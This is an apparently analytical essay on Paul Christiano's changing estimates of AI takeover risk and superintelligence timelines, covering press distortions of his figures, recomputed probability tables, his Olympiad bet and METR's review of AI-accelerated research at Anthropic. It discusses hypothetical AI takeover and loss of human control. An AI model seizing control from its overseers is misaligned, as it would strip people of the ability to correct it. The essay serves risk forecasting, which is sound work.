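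Shlegeris's 20% also covers more than a takeover. It is his estimate of the chance that misalignment stops people from living normally within a year, which includes collateral damage from a major war or the release of biological weapons. It therefore can't be used for Christiano's one-year figure, even as an approximation.

Other outlets repeated the mistake. The next day, 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026) told Ukrainian readers that an OpenAI board member thought people could be enslaved or dead within a year, and attributed the 20% to Christiano.

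Wilkins also distorted Christiano's coin-flip estimate. The article opens with the claim that, according to Christiano, a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had said three years. He had also given the coin flip as the odds if developers go as fast as they can, and hoped that the real odds were better. Wilkins presented this figure for a reckless scenario as the best odds people could hope for, although the article quotes Christiano's condition a few lines later. Wilkins also wrote that Christiano predicted AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", but the remark quoted in the article includes no such deadline.

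Other reports made smaller changes. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail...* (2026) kept a condition in its headline and explained that the 50% depends on what companies do. But failing to take proactive steps is a vaguer condition than building AI as fast and as easily as possible, and a company could fail to take those steps while moving fairly slowly. The article also gave the one-year risk as a flat 10%, while Constantin used "about 10%" in the headline and quoted Christiano's looser wording in the text.

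Dellinger reported the full-speed condition, the three-year period and both September figures but, unlike Christiano, treated a takeover as the "total annihilation of humanity". Dellinger joked that if companies held back a little, the odds would be closer to a dice roll than a coin flip. A one-in-six chance is about 17%, which happens to be close to the 15% Christiano had given in September for the same three-year period, taking into account the precautions people were likely to take.

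## The old and new numbers on a common basis

The table sets Christiano's takeover estimates from 2023 and 2026 beside the forecasts of AI progress that a comparison needs.

| Date | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 10% to 20% | Takeover in which many or most humans die | None stated | None stated |
| April 2023 | About 50% | "Doom", apparently any ruined future | Shortly after human-level AI | None stated |
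| April 2023 | 22% | Takeover | No calendar date; almost all within ten years of powerful AI | All things considered |
| April 2023 | 15% | Takeover by AI that humans built | No calendar date | All things considered |
| Spring 2023 | 50% | Takeover by AI that humans built | No calendar date | No effort to avoid it |
| Spring 2023 | 80% to 90% | Takeover | Eventually | No effort, indefinitely, and nothing else goes wrong |
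| October 2023 | 15% | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | By 2030 | Allows for slowdowns |
| October 2023 | 40% | AI able to build a Dyson sphere | By 2040 | Allows for slowdowns |
| September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year | All things considered |
| September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 3 years | All things considered |
| November 2026 | About 50% | Takeover | 3 years | Full speed |
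| November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | Takeover | 1 year | Apparently all things considered |
| November 2026 | Significantly more than 10% | Takeover | 1 year | Full speed |
| November 2026 | About 1/3 | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown |

The 22% estimate has no calendar date and allows for likely precautions, while the 50% estimate covers three years of AI development at full speed. The shorter period lowers the probability and dropping precautions raises it, so the two differences partly offset each other. The change from 22% to 50% greatly understates how much Christiano's estimate of near-term risk rose, but it probably overstates how much more dangerous he now thinks superintelligence would be once it exists.

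In 2023, press coverage was already leaving out the time periods attached to Christiano's estimates. Fortune (2023) wrote that he saw a very decent chance of calamity "in the near future". But in the passage it quoted, he gave even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, which might not happen for decades.

The September and Toronto figures also cover slightly different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz separates the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome from the later moment when AI systems are visibly in charge. Christiano's September figures are for an irreversible loss of control, which is closer to the earlier point, while his Toronto definition, in which AI systems call the shots, is closer to the later one. The same beliefs would therefore give a slightly lower number in Toronto than in September, so the change of wording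 can't explain why his November figures were higher.

In 2026, Christiano has not given a probability of mass death. In October 2023 he told Patel that he had guessed 50-50 on whether AI systems that took over would kill people. If he still thinks about half of takeovers would kill most people, the 15% estimate from September implies a 7% or 8% chance of a takeover within three years that kills most people.

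### Risk before 2030

Christiano did not do the arithmetic that follows. It combines figures he gave separately, and he has not endorsed the results.

In 2023 Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI able to build a Dyson sphere would exist by 2030. A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy, and Patel chose it as a marker for extremely advanced AI. If such AI has a 22% chance of leading to a takeover, the chance that it arrives by 2030 and a takeover follows is about 3% (0.15 × 0.22 = 0.033). Combining the two figures is fairly reasonable because Christiano said in October that the 15% was six to nine months old, which dates it to early 2023.

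This calculation treats AI that can build a Dyson sphere as equivalent to powerful AI. That is a fair match because Christiano thought AI able to do all human intellectual work might come only weeks or months before AI able to build the sphere, though he thought AI would be doing many human jobs well before then.

The calculation also uses 22% as the risk once powerful AI exists, but 22% is the overall chance of takeover. If there was a 10% chance that powerful AI would never arrive, the risk given its arrival would be about 24%, which would raise the estimate slightly. The estimate would be lower if a takeover came several years after the AI. If the AI arrives in 2029, most of the ten years in which Christiano expected trouble fall after 2030, so the chance of a takeover by 2030 is below 3%.

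The weakest assumption is that AI arriving early adds no risk. Arrival in 2028 would leave less time for alignment research and for governments to prepare than arrival in 2045. Christiano said in 2019 that the expected loss from misalignment would be higher if AI came soon. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Figures as he gave them | 15% × 22% | 3.3% |
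| Only takeovers by AI that humans built | 15% × 15% | 2.3% |
| 10% chance that powerful AI never arrives | 15% × 24% | 3.7% |
| AI by 2030 is half as likely again | 22.5% × 22% | 5.0% |
| Early arrival doubles the risk | 15% × 44% | 6.6% |
| Nobody makes any effort to prevent takeover | 15% × 50% | 7.5% |

The fourth row reflects Christiano's doubt about his timeline. He told Patel that his 40% for 2040 might need to be 60%, so the row also multiplies the 2030 figure by 1.5.

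September's three-year estimate is the best one to compare with these results because it runs to September 2029, only a few months short of 2030, and, like the 22%, allows for the precautions people will probably take. On that basis, the estimated risk of takeover before 2030 rose from about 3% to 15%, a four- to fivefold increase. If early arrival doubles the risk, the earlier figure is 6.6%, and the estimate still more than doubled.

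The same method gives a risk of about 9% for the period to 2040 (0.40 × 0.22), or 13% with the higher timeline figure. So in September 2026 Christiano saw more risk in the next three years than his 2023 figures imply for the 17 years from 2023 to 2040.

The one-year figures differ even more. A risk of 3.3% spread evenly from October 2023 to the start of 2030 comes to about 0.5% a year. Most of the risk would fall near the end of that period, when the AI would be more likely to exist, but even putting all of it in the last three years gives only 1.1% a year. In September 2026 Christiano gave 4% for the next year, and in November he gave a figure closer to 10% than to 1%. If he meant 10%, his estimate for a single year is about three times the 3.3% he had implied for more than six years.

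### Risk once superintelligence exists

Dividing the chance of takeover by the chance of superintelligence gives the risk once superintelligence exists. Christiano's coin-flip estimate therefore implies a risk of at least 50%. The risk is exactly 50% if superintelligence is certain to arrive within three years at full speed, and higher if it might not.

Christiano does not appear to have published a three-year probability of superintelligence, but it can be roughly estimated from his one-year figure of about one in three. If the chance stays at one in three each year until superintelligence arrives, the three-year probability is about 70% (1 − (2/3)³). The implied risk is then about 71% (0.5 ÷ 0.7).

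That guess could be too low or too high. More computing power and better AI researchers might raise the yearly chance of superintelligence, and a 90% chance over three years would lower the implied risk to 56%. But a year without superintelligence would be evidence that it is harder to build than it looked. If the yearly chance fell from one in three to one in four and then one in five, the three-year chance would be 60% and the implied risk would be 83%. If takeover requires superintelligence and has about a 50% chance, the three-year chance of superintelligence can't be much below 50%.

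The one-year figures give a lower minimum. Dividing a full-speed takeover risk above 10% by a one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives a risk above 30% if superintelligence arrives. Christiano said "significantly more than" 10%, and if he meant 15%, the risk is 45%. Timing also matters more over one year. If superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any month and needs three months to take over, a quarter of arrivals come too late for a takeover within the year. Correcting for that raises the minimum from 30% to 40%.

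In 2023 Christiano put the risk of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. Building AI at full speed is a milder condition, because developers can still take quick precautions, such as using one model to monitor another. It is unclear how much milder, since Christiano did not define "no effort" exactly and thought the answer depended heavily on the definition. The Toronto wording narrows the difference a little, because it describes developers building AI in the easiest way as well as the fastest.

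So the same beliefs should lead to a lower estimate at full speed than with no effort to reduce the risk. In 2023 he expected realistic precautions to cut the risk from human-built AI from 50% to 15%. If the quick and cheap precautions accounted for half of that reduction, his 2023 figure for full speed would have been about 33%. The November 2026 minimum of 50% is clearly higher than that, and 71% is more than double.

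But this comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the 50% from 2023 leaves out many of the takeovers Christiano now worries about. It covers AI that humans built, plus anything that happens before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems soon start building their successors, and in 2023 he counted a takeover by those successors separately. His figure for an eventual takeover, if people never made any effort, was 80% to 90%. An intelligence explosion could fit many generations of AI into three years, so the right comparison is between 50% and 90%. The full-speed figure of 71% falls within that range, so it need not mean he became more pessimistic.

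The all-things-considered figures avoid the problem of comparing full speed with no effort. In September, Christiano's estimate of the chance of takeover within three years was 15%. If he gave superintelligence a 68% chance of arriving in that time, the implied risk once it existed was 22% (0.15 ÷ 0.68), the same as his overall takeover figure in 2023. A 50% chance of arrival implies a 30% risk, and a 40% chance about 38%. His actual figure for arrival was probably below 68%, since even November's one-in-three chance a year, which assumes no slowdown, comes to only about 70% over three years. The September estimate therefore suggests that the risk had risen, but probably not by much.

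### Yearly rates

If the risk of takeover is 10% a year, the three-year risk is 27%, because humans have a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of keeping control for all three years. Multiplying the yearly risk by three would give too high a figure, because a takeover in the first year leaves none to happen in the second. For the three-year risk to reach 50%, the yearly risk must be about 21%.

Christiano's two full-speed estimates are therefore consistent. He told Patel that the yearly risk was significantly more than 10%, and 21% fits that description. In Toronto, Wells reported, he said much of the three-year risk was "further out", so the first year should be somewhat safer than the other two. If the risk is 15% in the first year, it must be about 23% in each of the next two for the three-year total to reach 50%.

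Taken literally, the November figure of about 10% is harder to reconcile with September's 15% over three years. If each later year is at least as dangerous as the first, a 10% risk for the coming year means at least 27% over three. Christiano would then have nearly doubled his three-year estimate in two months. But if "more like a 10% risk" meant 5%, the three-year figure would be at least 14%, close to his September estimate. His podcast remark is compatible with both.

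### How much of the difference could be noise

When Christiano published the 22% in 2023, he told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", which is less precision than it takes to tell 20% from 30%. He also described his timeline figures to Patel as "pretty made up".

Christiano gave the example of saying 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another, usually without having learned anything new. That spread, which roughly halves or doubles the odds, can serve as a rough margin of error, and the table applies it to both years. The first two figures for 2023 each combine a timeline estimate with a takeover estimate, so their ranges allow for errors in both at once.

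| Comparison | 2023 figure | Range | 2026 figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover before 2030, all things considered | 3% | 1% to 9% | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| Takeover in one year, all things considered | 1% | 0.3% to 3% | 10% | 5% to 18% |
| Takeover given superintelligence, all things considered | 22% | 12% to 36% | 30% | 18% to 46% |
| Takeover given superintelligence, few or no precautions | 50% | 33% to 67% | 71% | 55% to 83% |

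The one-year risk still shows a rise on a common basis, because the highest figure for 2023 is below the lowest for November 2026. The rise in the risk before 2030 is slightly less clear, because the old and new ranges overlap, though only between 8% and 9%. For both estimates to fall in that overlap, Christiano would have had to understate the two 2023 figures and overstate the one from September.

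The ranges for takeover given superintelligence overlap heavily. A move from 22% to 30% is no larger than the daily variation Christiano described. The move from 50% to 71% is larger, but it depends on a guess about the chance of superintelligence, and the two percentages apply under different conditions. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that he became more pessimistic about controlling superintelligence.

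### Whether only the timing moved

Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have given a similar picture in 2016. If so, combining Christiano's 2023 takeover estimates with his 2026 forecasts of superintelligence should give roughly his 2026 takeover estimates.

For the coming year, the old and new numbers are close. Multiplying a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by a 22% risk of takeover gives about 7%, which is nearer 10% than 1%. Allowing for a possible slowdown might reduce the chance of superintelligence to one in four and the result to between 5% and 6%, which is at the limit of what his wording could mean. However, the 22% covered takeovers up to ten years after powerful AI, so getting 7% within a single year requires nearly all of that risk to fall within months. Expecting a faster takeoff could explain this, but then his views would have changed on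 the speed of takeoff as well as the date.

For three years at full speed, the result depends on which of his 2023 figures applies. Multiplying a 70% chance of superintelligence by the 50% no-effort risk gives 35%, well short of a coin flip. Replacing the 50% with 85%, the middle of his range for an eventual takeover without any effort, gives about 60%. His actual estimate lies between the two results.

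The 2026 estimates can also be converted into a figure with no calendar date, like the 22%. Suppose that in September Christiano gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within three years and still saw a 22% risk of takeover if it came later. Adding the later risk to his 15% gives 26% (0.15 + 0.5 × 0.22). The total would be somewhat higher, because people might keep control of superintelligence until 2029 and lose it afterwards. But 26% is still close to 22%, so his estimate of the overall chance of an AI takeover may have changed little between 2023 and September 2026, even though his estimate for the years before 2030 rose by a factor of four or five.

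The rival reading is that Christiano has also come to think superintelligence would be harder to control. Much of the support for this comes from other people's summaries of his November podcast. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, paraphrases him as saying that things will probably end badly unless AI systems find a clever solution that people have not thought of. Patel summarises him as thinking that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

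Neither remark, though bleak, requires a higher figure than he gave in 2023. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems find a new solution that works, and a 60% chance of takeover if they don't. The overall risk is then 30%. For it to reach 71%, the chance of finding a solution would have to be below 30%, even if takeover were certain without one. Patel's summary also allows for several approaches to be used together. Three independent approaches with a 30% chance each would give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. Doubts about existing methods were also not new, since in 2021 Christiano had given only 50-50 odds that researchers could develop an alignment algorithm for powerful AI that looked on paper as if it should work.

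The two readings may also describe the same change. The 22% was an average over many possible arrival dates, most of them after 2040. In 2023 Christiano could have believed that the risk was 44% if powerful AI arrived before 2030 and about 20% if it arrived later. With a 15% chance of early arrival and a 10% chance that it never comes, those figures average to 22%. If he then came to expect early arrival, his estimate of the risk once powerful AI exists would rise towards 44%, even though he had not changed his mind about how dangerous arrival in any given year would be.

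Christiano published no such breakdown, so this remains a possibility. It fits his 2019 remark that the loss would be greater if AI came soon, and it would explain why his estimate of the risk given superintelligence seems to have risen somewhat while his overall view stayed much the same.

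## His earlier timeline forecasts and how they turned out

Christiano has been forecasting dates for advanced AI since at least 2018. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, *Paul Christiano on finding real solutions to the AI alignment problem*, he discussed the decade in which human labour might become obsolete and argued that machine learning might take over scientific research before it could do most other tasks. In early 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, commonly defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. About a year later he gave a harder milestone, AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

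So his timelines had already shortened a good deal by October 2023, when Patel introduced them as "relatively modest". They were also less settled than a reader might infer from the two round numbers.

### What the 2030 forecast required

A Dyson sphere around the Sun would, by Christiano's rough estimate, collect a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. He found it a slightly odd test of an AI, because building one depends on a civilization's physical infrastructure as well as its intelligence. He was also thinking of industry growing about a billionfold, which takes 30 doublings. An economy that grows 3.5% a year doubles every 20 years, so 30 doublings would take six centuries.

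Growth that fast is conceivable only if AI does the work, so AI has to be doing human jobs some time before anyone can build the sphere. When Christiano spoke to Patel, 2030 was six years and three months away, and he reasoned that AI would need to be doing human jobs within three or four years, between October 2026 and October 2027. That left a couple of years for everything else, a gap he thought was on the long side among Patel's guests.

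His 15% for 2030 was therefore largely a forecast about 2026 and 2027. Christiano said his sense that things take longer than people expect was strongest over three or four years and weaker over 10 or 20.

### How he got to 15%

Patel asked whether two more generations of models after GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, would be enough. He assumed that each generation would have ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and need ten times as much training data. Each generation would then take 100 times as much computing as the one before, so the second would take 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

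Christiano answered for a somewhat bigger jump, to a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective training compute. Effective compute also counts better algorithms, so a new method that gets the same result from half the computing counts as a doubling. His reasoning had three steps.

1. Would the model be smart enough? He gave this about 50%. There was a good chance that it would be better than a human in all the relevant ways, and a good chance that it wouldn't.
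2. If it was smart enough, could companies simply put it to work? He gave this about 50% too. Companies might have to collect large amounts of data about each job, train the model further on that data and reorganize their workflows. A new employee picks up much of this by watching and doing, but models learn differently.
3. What might slow things down? People might deliberately delay the technology, for good or bad reasons, or just be bad at deploying it. Developers might also fail to build a model that large within three or four years.

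The first two steps give 25% (0.5 × 0.5). Christiano gave no number for the third, but it has to multiply the 25% by 0.6 to reach 15%.

Christiano was explaining a number he already had, 40% by 2040, and the explanation didn't fit it very well. Patel asked how even odds of human-level intelligence within about four years could lead to only 40% after 13 more years of scaling and engineering. Christiano conceded that the two parts of his explanation would suggest something like 60%. He had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection.

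He said the 40% probably dated from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or from before he had seen GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. But he had earlier said both figures were six to nine months old, which would date them after ChatGPT's release. Either way, he had not revisited them after seeing what the newest models could do.

The 15% may have been low for the same reason. When Christiano first considered the larger model, he gave a half to two-thirds chance that it would still need a lot of work before it could do many jobs. That leaves a third to a half chance that it could replace workers directly, rather than a quarter. With the same 40% reduction for delays, the estimate becomes 20% to 30% by 2030.

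### Why he did not extrapolate

Christiano thought there was no trend worth extrapolating. Researchers could predict quite well how a model's loss, its error at predicting the next word, would fall as they added computing power, but nobody knew what level of loss corresponded to being able to do a job or automate research. He agreed with Patel that it would be really weird if a bigger model wasn't smarter, but he still didn't know how big a model had to be to do either.

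Christiano therefore spread his probability fairly evenly over the coming years. He suspected that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had concentrated more of his around a particular date. Christiano thought his own odds of something really crazy happening within a year might be similar to Amodei's or even higher.

Christiano gave several technical reasons to expect a later date. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, while a model learning to do a month-long job might get only one useful verdict, at the end of the month. In the worst case, he said, training costs would rise in proportion to the length of the task. He also expected next-word prediction to become less effective as a training method as models got smarter. He thought enlarging GPT-4 without changing much else would eventually produce a model that could replace human workers, but probably only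 at a very large size.

He expected any given number of researchers to improve algorithms more slowly over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first. This slowdown had been hard to see because the field was growing. Hundreds of people were effectively searching for improvements in 2023, and he thought the number could rise to tens of thousands. He expected better algorithms to multiply effective compute by 1,000 to 10,000 by 2040.

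A comparison with the brain suggested the opposite. Christiano had once looked into how well human inventions perform against their biological counterparts, such as solar panels against leaves and cameras against eyes. The biological versions were typically around 1,000 times better, and their advantage was larger still if manufacturing costs were included. So he wouldn't be surprised if machine learning was 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient than a brain. An estimate mentioned in the interview put a brain's lifetime computation at about 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 times that is 10²⁷. Patel's guess for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵, which left a gap of about 50 times that Christiano called "not so far".

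He did not think AI would need a breakthrough to reach human level. He was usually more optimistic than people who said it needed new insights, and expected the ordinary changes engineers make when scaling something up by a factor of 100,000. He had more sympathy for people who couldn't see how AI could fail to reach human level within three years than for people who ruled it out within eight.

When Patel asked what would change his mind, Christiano said he would adjust his forecast each time training compute grew tenfold, by comparing the new model with what he had expected. He would also learn a lot from the economic value of AI systems and how fast it was growing, because going from one automated job to the next is a much shorter leap than going from an impressive chat to automated research. Unfortunately, he said, by the time that trend was clear, the world would probably be a year or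 two from "the end of days".

Patel doubted that economic value would give much warning, because a chimpanzee that slowly became more intelligent might be worth nothing to an employer until it was nearly human, and then suddenly worth a great deal. Christiano replied that a fully domesticated chimpanzee, trying its best to be useful, would already be worth quite a lot. But he agreed the change could be fairly abrupt with AI, since one generation of models might differ from the next by more than a human differs from a chimpanzee.

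### The forecast three years later

Nobody can score the 2030 forecast yet, and an event with a 15% chance can happen without making the forecast wrong. But the deadline for another of Christiano's predictions passed in October 2026. He had told Patel it was 50-50 whether AI would "have basically the smarts there" within three years.

That month, Benjamin Todd (2026) wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of recent AI forecasts, that AI seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and had solved hundreds of other open problems. Yet it had not had a large effect on GDP or employment. This is roughly what one would expect if the first half of Christiano's forecast had largely come true and the second had not. AI is smart enough for some of the hardest intellectual work, but it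 hasn't simply slotted into most jobs. Mathematics may make AI look more capable than it is at other work, though, because a proof is much easier to check than a month of office work.

His 2023 and November 2026 forecasts are also closer than they appear from the headline numbers. In 2023, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would be ready to replace human workers by around October 2027, before allowing for delays. In November 2026, he gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slows down. The dates are nearly the same and neither estimate allows for a slowdown, but superintelligence is a much higher bar, so his view has still changed a lot.

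He has also relaxed his 2023 assumption that AI would be doing ordinary jobs a couple of years before the most extreme developments. In his 2026 scenario, a company automates its own research while the rest of the economy changes only moderately. The fact that AI still does few jobs is therefore a much weaker reason to expect a long wait than it was under the 2023 forecast. He had already mentioned in his 2018 interview that research might be automated first.

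### The Olympiad bet

Christiano's clearest miss was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. He had bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would probably not win a gold medal there by 2025.

The bet came out of a long written dialogue in November 2021, in which Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI progress would come in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games with much less practice than earlier programs, might refute Christiano's view outright. Christiano disagreed, because he expected few giant jumps only in fields where many people were already making steady progress, and few people were working on this benchmark. He also didn't find a fourfold improvement in a year astonishing after earlier annual gains of about two and four times.

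Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by pointing to isolated events to which Christiano would have given a 10% chance, unless Yudkowsky had given them a higher chance. Christiano offered to state predictions in advance, and the Olympiad was one of the few questions on which they found a clear disagreement.

Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky did not bet on that.

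Christiano had raised his estimate of AI's chance of a gold medal considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, several kinds of problems suit machines, and AI would have four attempts. He thought a silver or bronze medal was much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit" rather than money, a measure of how much more an observer should trust the winner. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice the probability Christiano did (16% ÷ 8%), and a factor of two is one bit. If it didn't, Christiano would have been ahead by a factor of only 1.1 (92% ÷ 84%), or about an eighth of a bit. A reader objected that doubling anyone's credibility over a question neither man had studied closely was far too much. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

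Readers also warned him that he might lose. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano suspected that most AI academics would side with him, but said he was uneasy about the bet and would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a harder competition pointed out that in 2015 five of the six problems might have been within reach of a program built for such questions, so a gold medal could come well before AI could solve the hardest problems.

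OpenAI announced a gold-medal result on 19 July 2025, as a reader noted that day under *i bet usd500 on ai winning the imo gold medal by 2026*, and Google reported its own within days. The bet had a public counterpart on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, titled *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A commenter there, evidently Christiano, had written that he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

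He had written in advance that a gold medal, which would lose him the bet, might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard", or very abrupt, takeoff from 30% to 50%. It would also suggest his error bars were too narrow. But he called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it gave little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded areas, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

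By July 2025 the first of those revisions was out of date, since he had reached 40% by early 2023 without any medal. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. The same doubling would raise 40% to 57%, and the 60% he had considered in October 2023 to 75%. Christiano has not endorsed either result. Both are probably too high, because some of the progress that led to the medal had already led him to shorten his timelines.

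The loss is only modest evidence that he forecasts badly. A good forecaster who gives many events an 8% chance will see about one in 12 of them happen. The loss is stronger evidence when combined with his 2023 figures, because he had good reason to think those were too low as well.

### His verdict and other people's records

In a November 2026 passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Christiano said he was generally "very happy with many of" his past AI predictions. Mowshowitz is harsher about forecasters as a group, and thinks that even those who expected fast progress, himself included, underestimated its speed.

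Christiano's satisfaction seems fair for the even odds he gave in 2023 that AI would be smart enough within three years, and for the idea that research might be among the first things AI takes over. It is harder to defend for his medal forecast. His 40% for 2040 also looks low, as he partly admitted at the time.

Todd's review of 18 months of AI progress finds that other forecasters also underestimated it. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

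| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
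| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, nearly the same odds Christiano had given an Olympiad gold. Like Christiano, he had expected a larger gap between the mathematics AI could already do and the next level up, in his case between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with original ideas.

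Todd traces many of his errors to a choice between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast or fall back to the older rate. He often forecast something halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had a similar experience. In January she forecast how long a software task AI could handle by the end of the year, leaning a little towards the faster trend, but by early March her forecasts already felt much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

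Christiano's error in 2023 was different, because he thought there was no trend to choose. That view was reasonable at the time and led him to wide error bars, but they don't explain why he kept 40% for 2040 when his own reasoning pointed to 60%. The simpler explanation is that he was quoting an old number.

Most of Todd's examples are test scores, which are weak evidence of when AI can replace workers or run its own research. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is closer to what Christiano was forecasting, and its timetable was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That falls within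 the three years Christiano warned about in Toronto. Not counting any speed-up from AI doing the research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay the takeoff further.

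## The evidence behind his shorter timelines, and the doubts about it

Christiano cited two recent developments when he explained his change of view to Patel. According to Constantin, these were that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and that the evaluation organisation METR had concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's finding bears directly on Christiano's forecast, because his route to superintelligence within a year begins with a company automating its own research.

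### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, four days before the first Toronto lecture. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and data on how employees use AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis.

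METR got more access than it had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what employees said.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where the instructions are clear and someone can grade the result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that restriction.

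The public part of the case relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, dating unreleased models by when most employees could use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

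That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa says that other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

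METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8). One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them.

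Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

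Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

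### From twice the pace to a one-year forecast

When superintelligence arrives depends on how much progress is still needed as well as on the pace. If the pace doubles and then stays constant, superintelligence that was four years away would take two, and superintelligence that was ten years away would take five. METR's estimate therefore supports a large chance of superintelligence within a year only for someone who already thought it was about two years away at the old pace, or who expects the pace to keep rising. Christiano was close to the first view by September, when he thought full automation of AI research might take anywhere from several months to several years.

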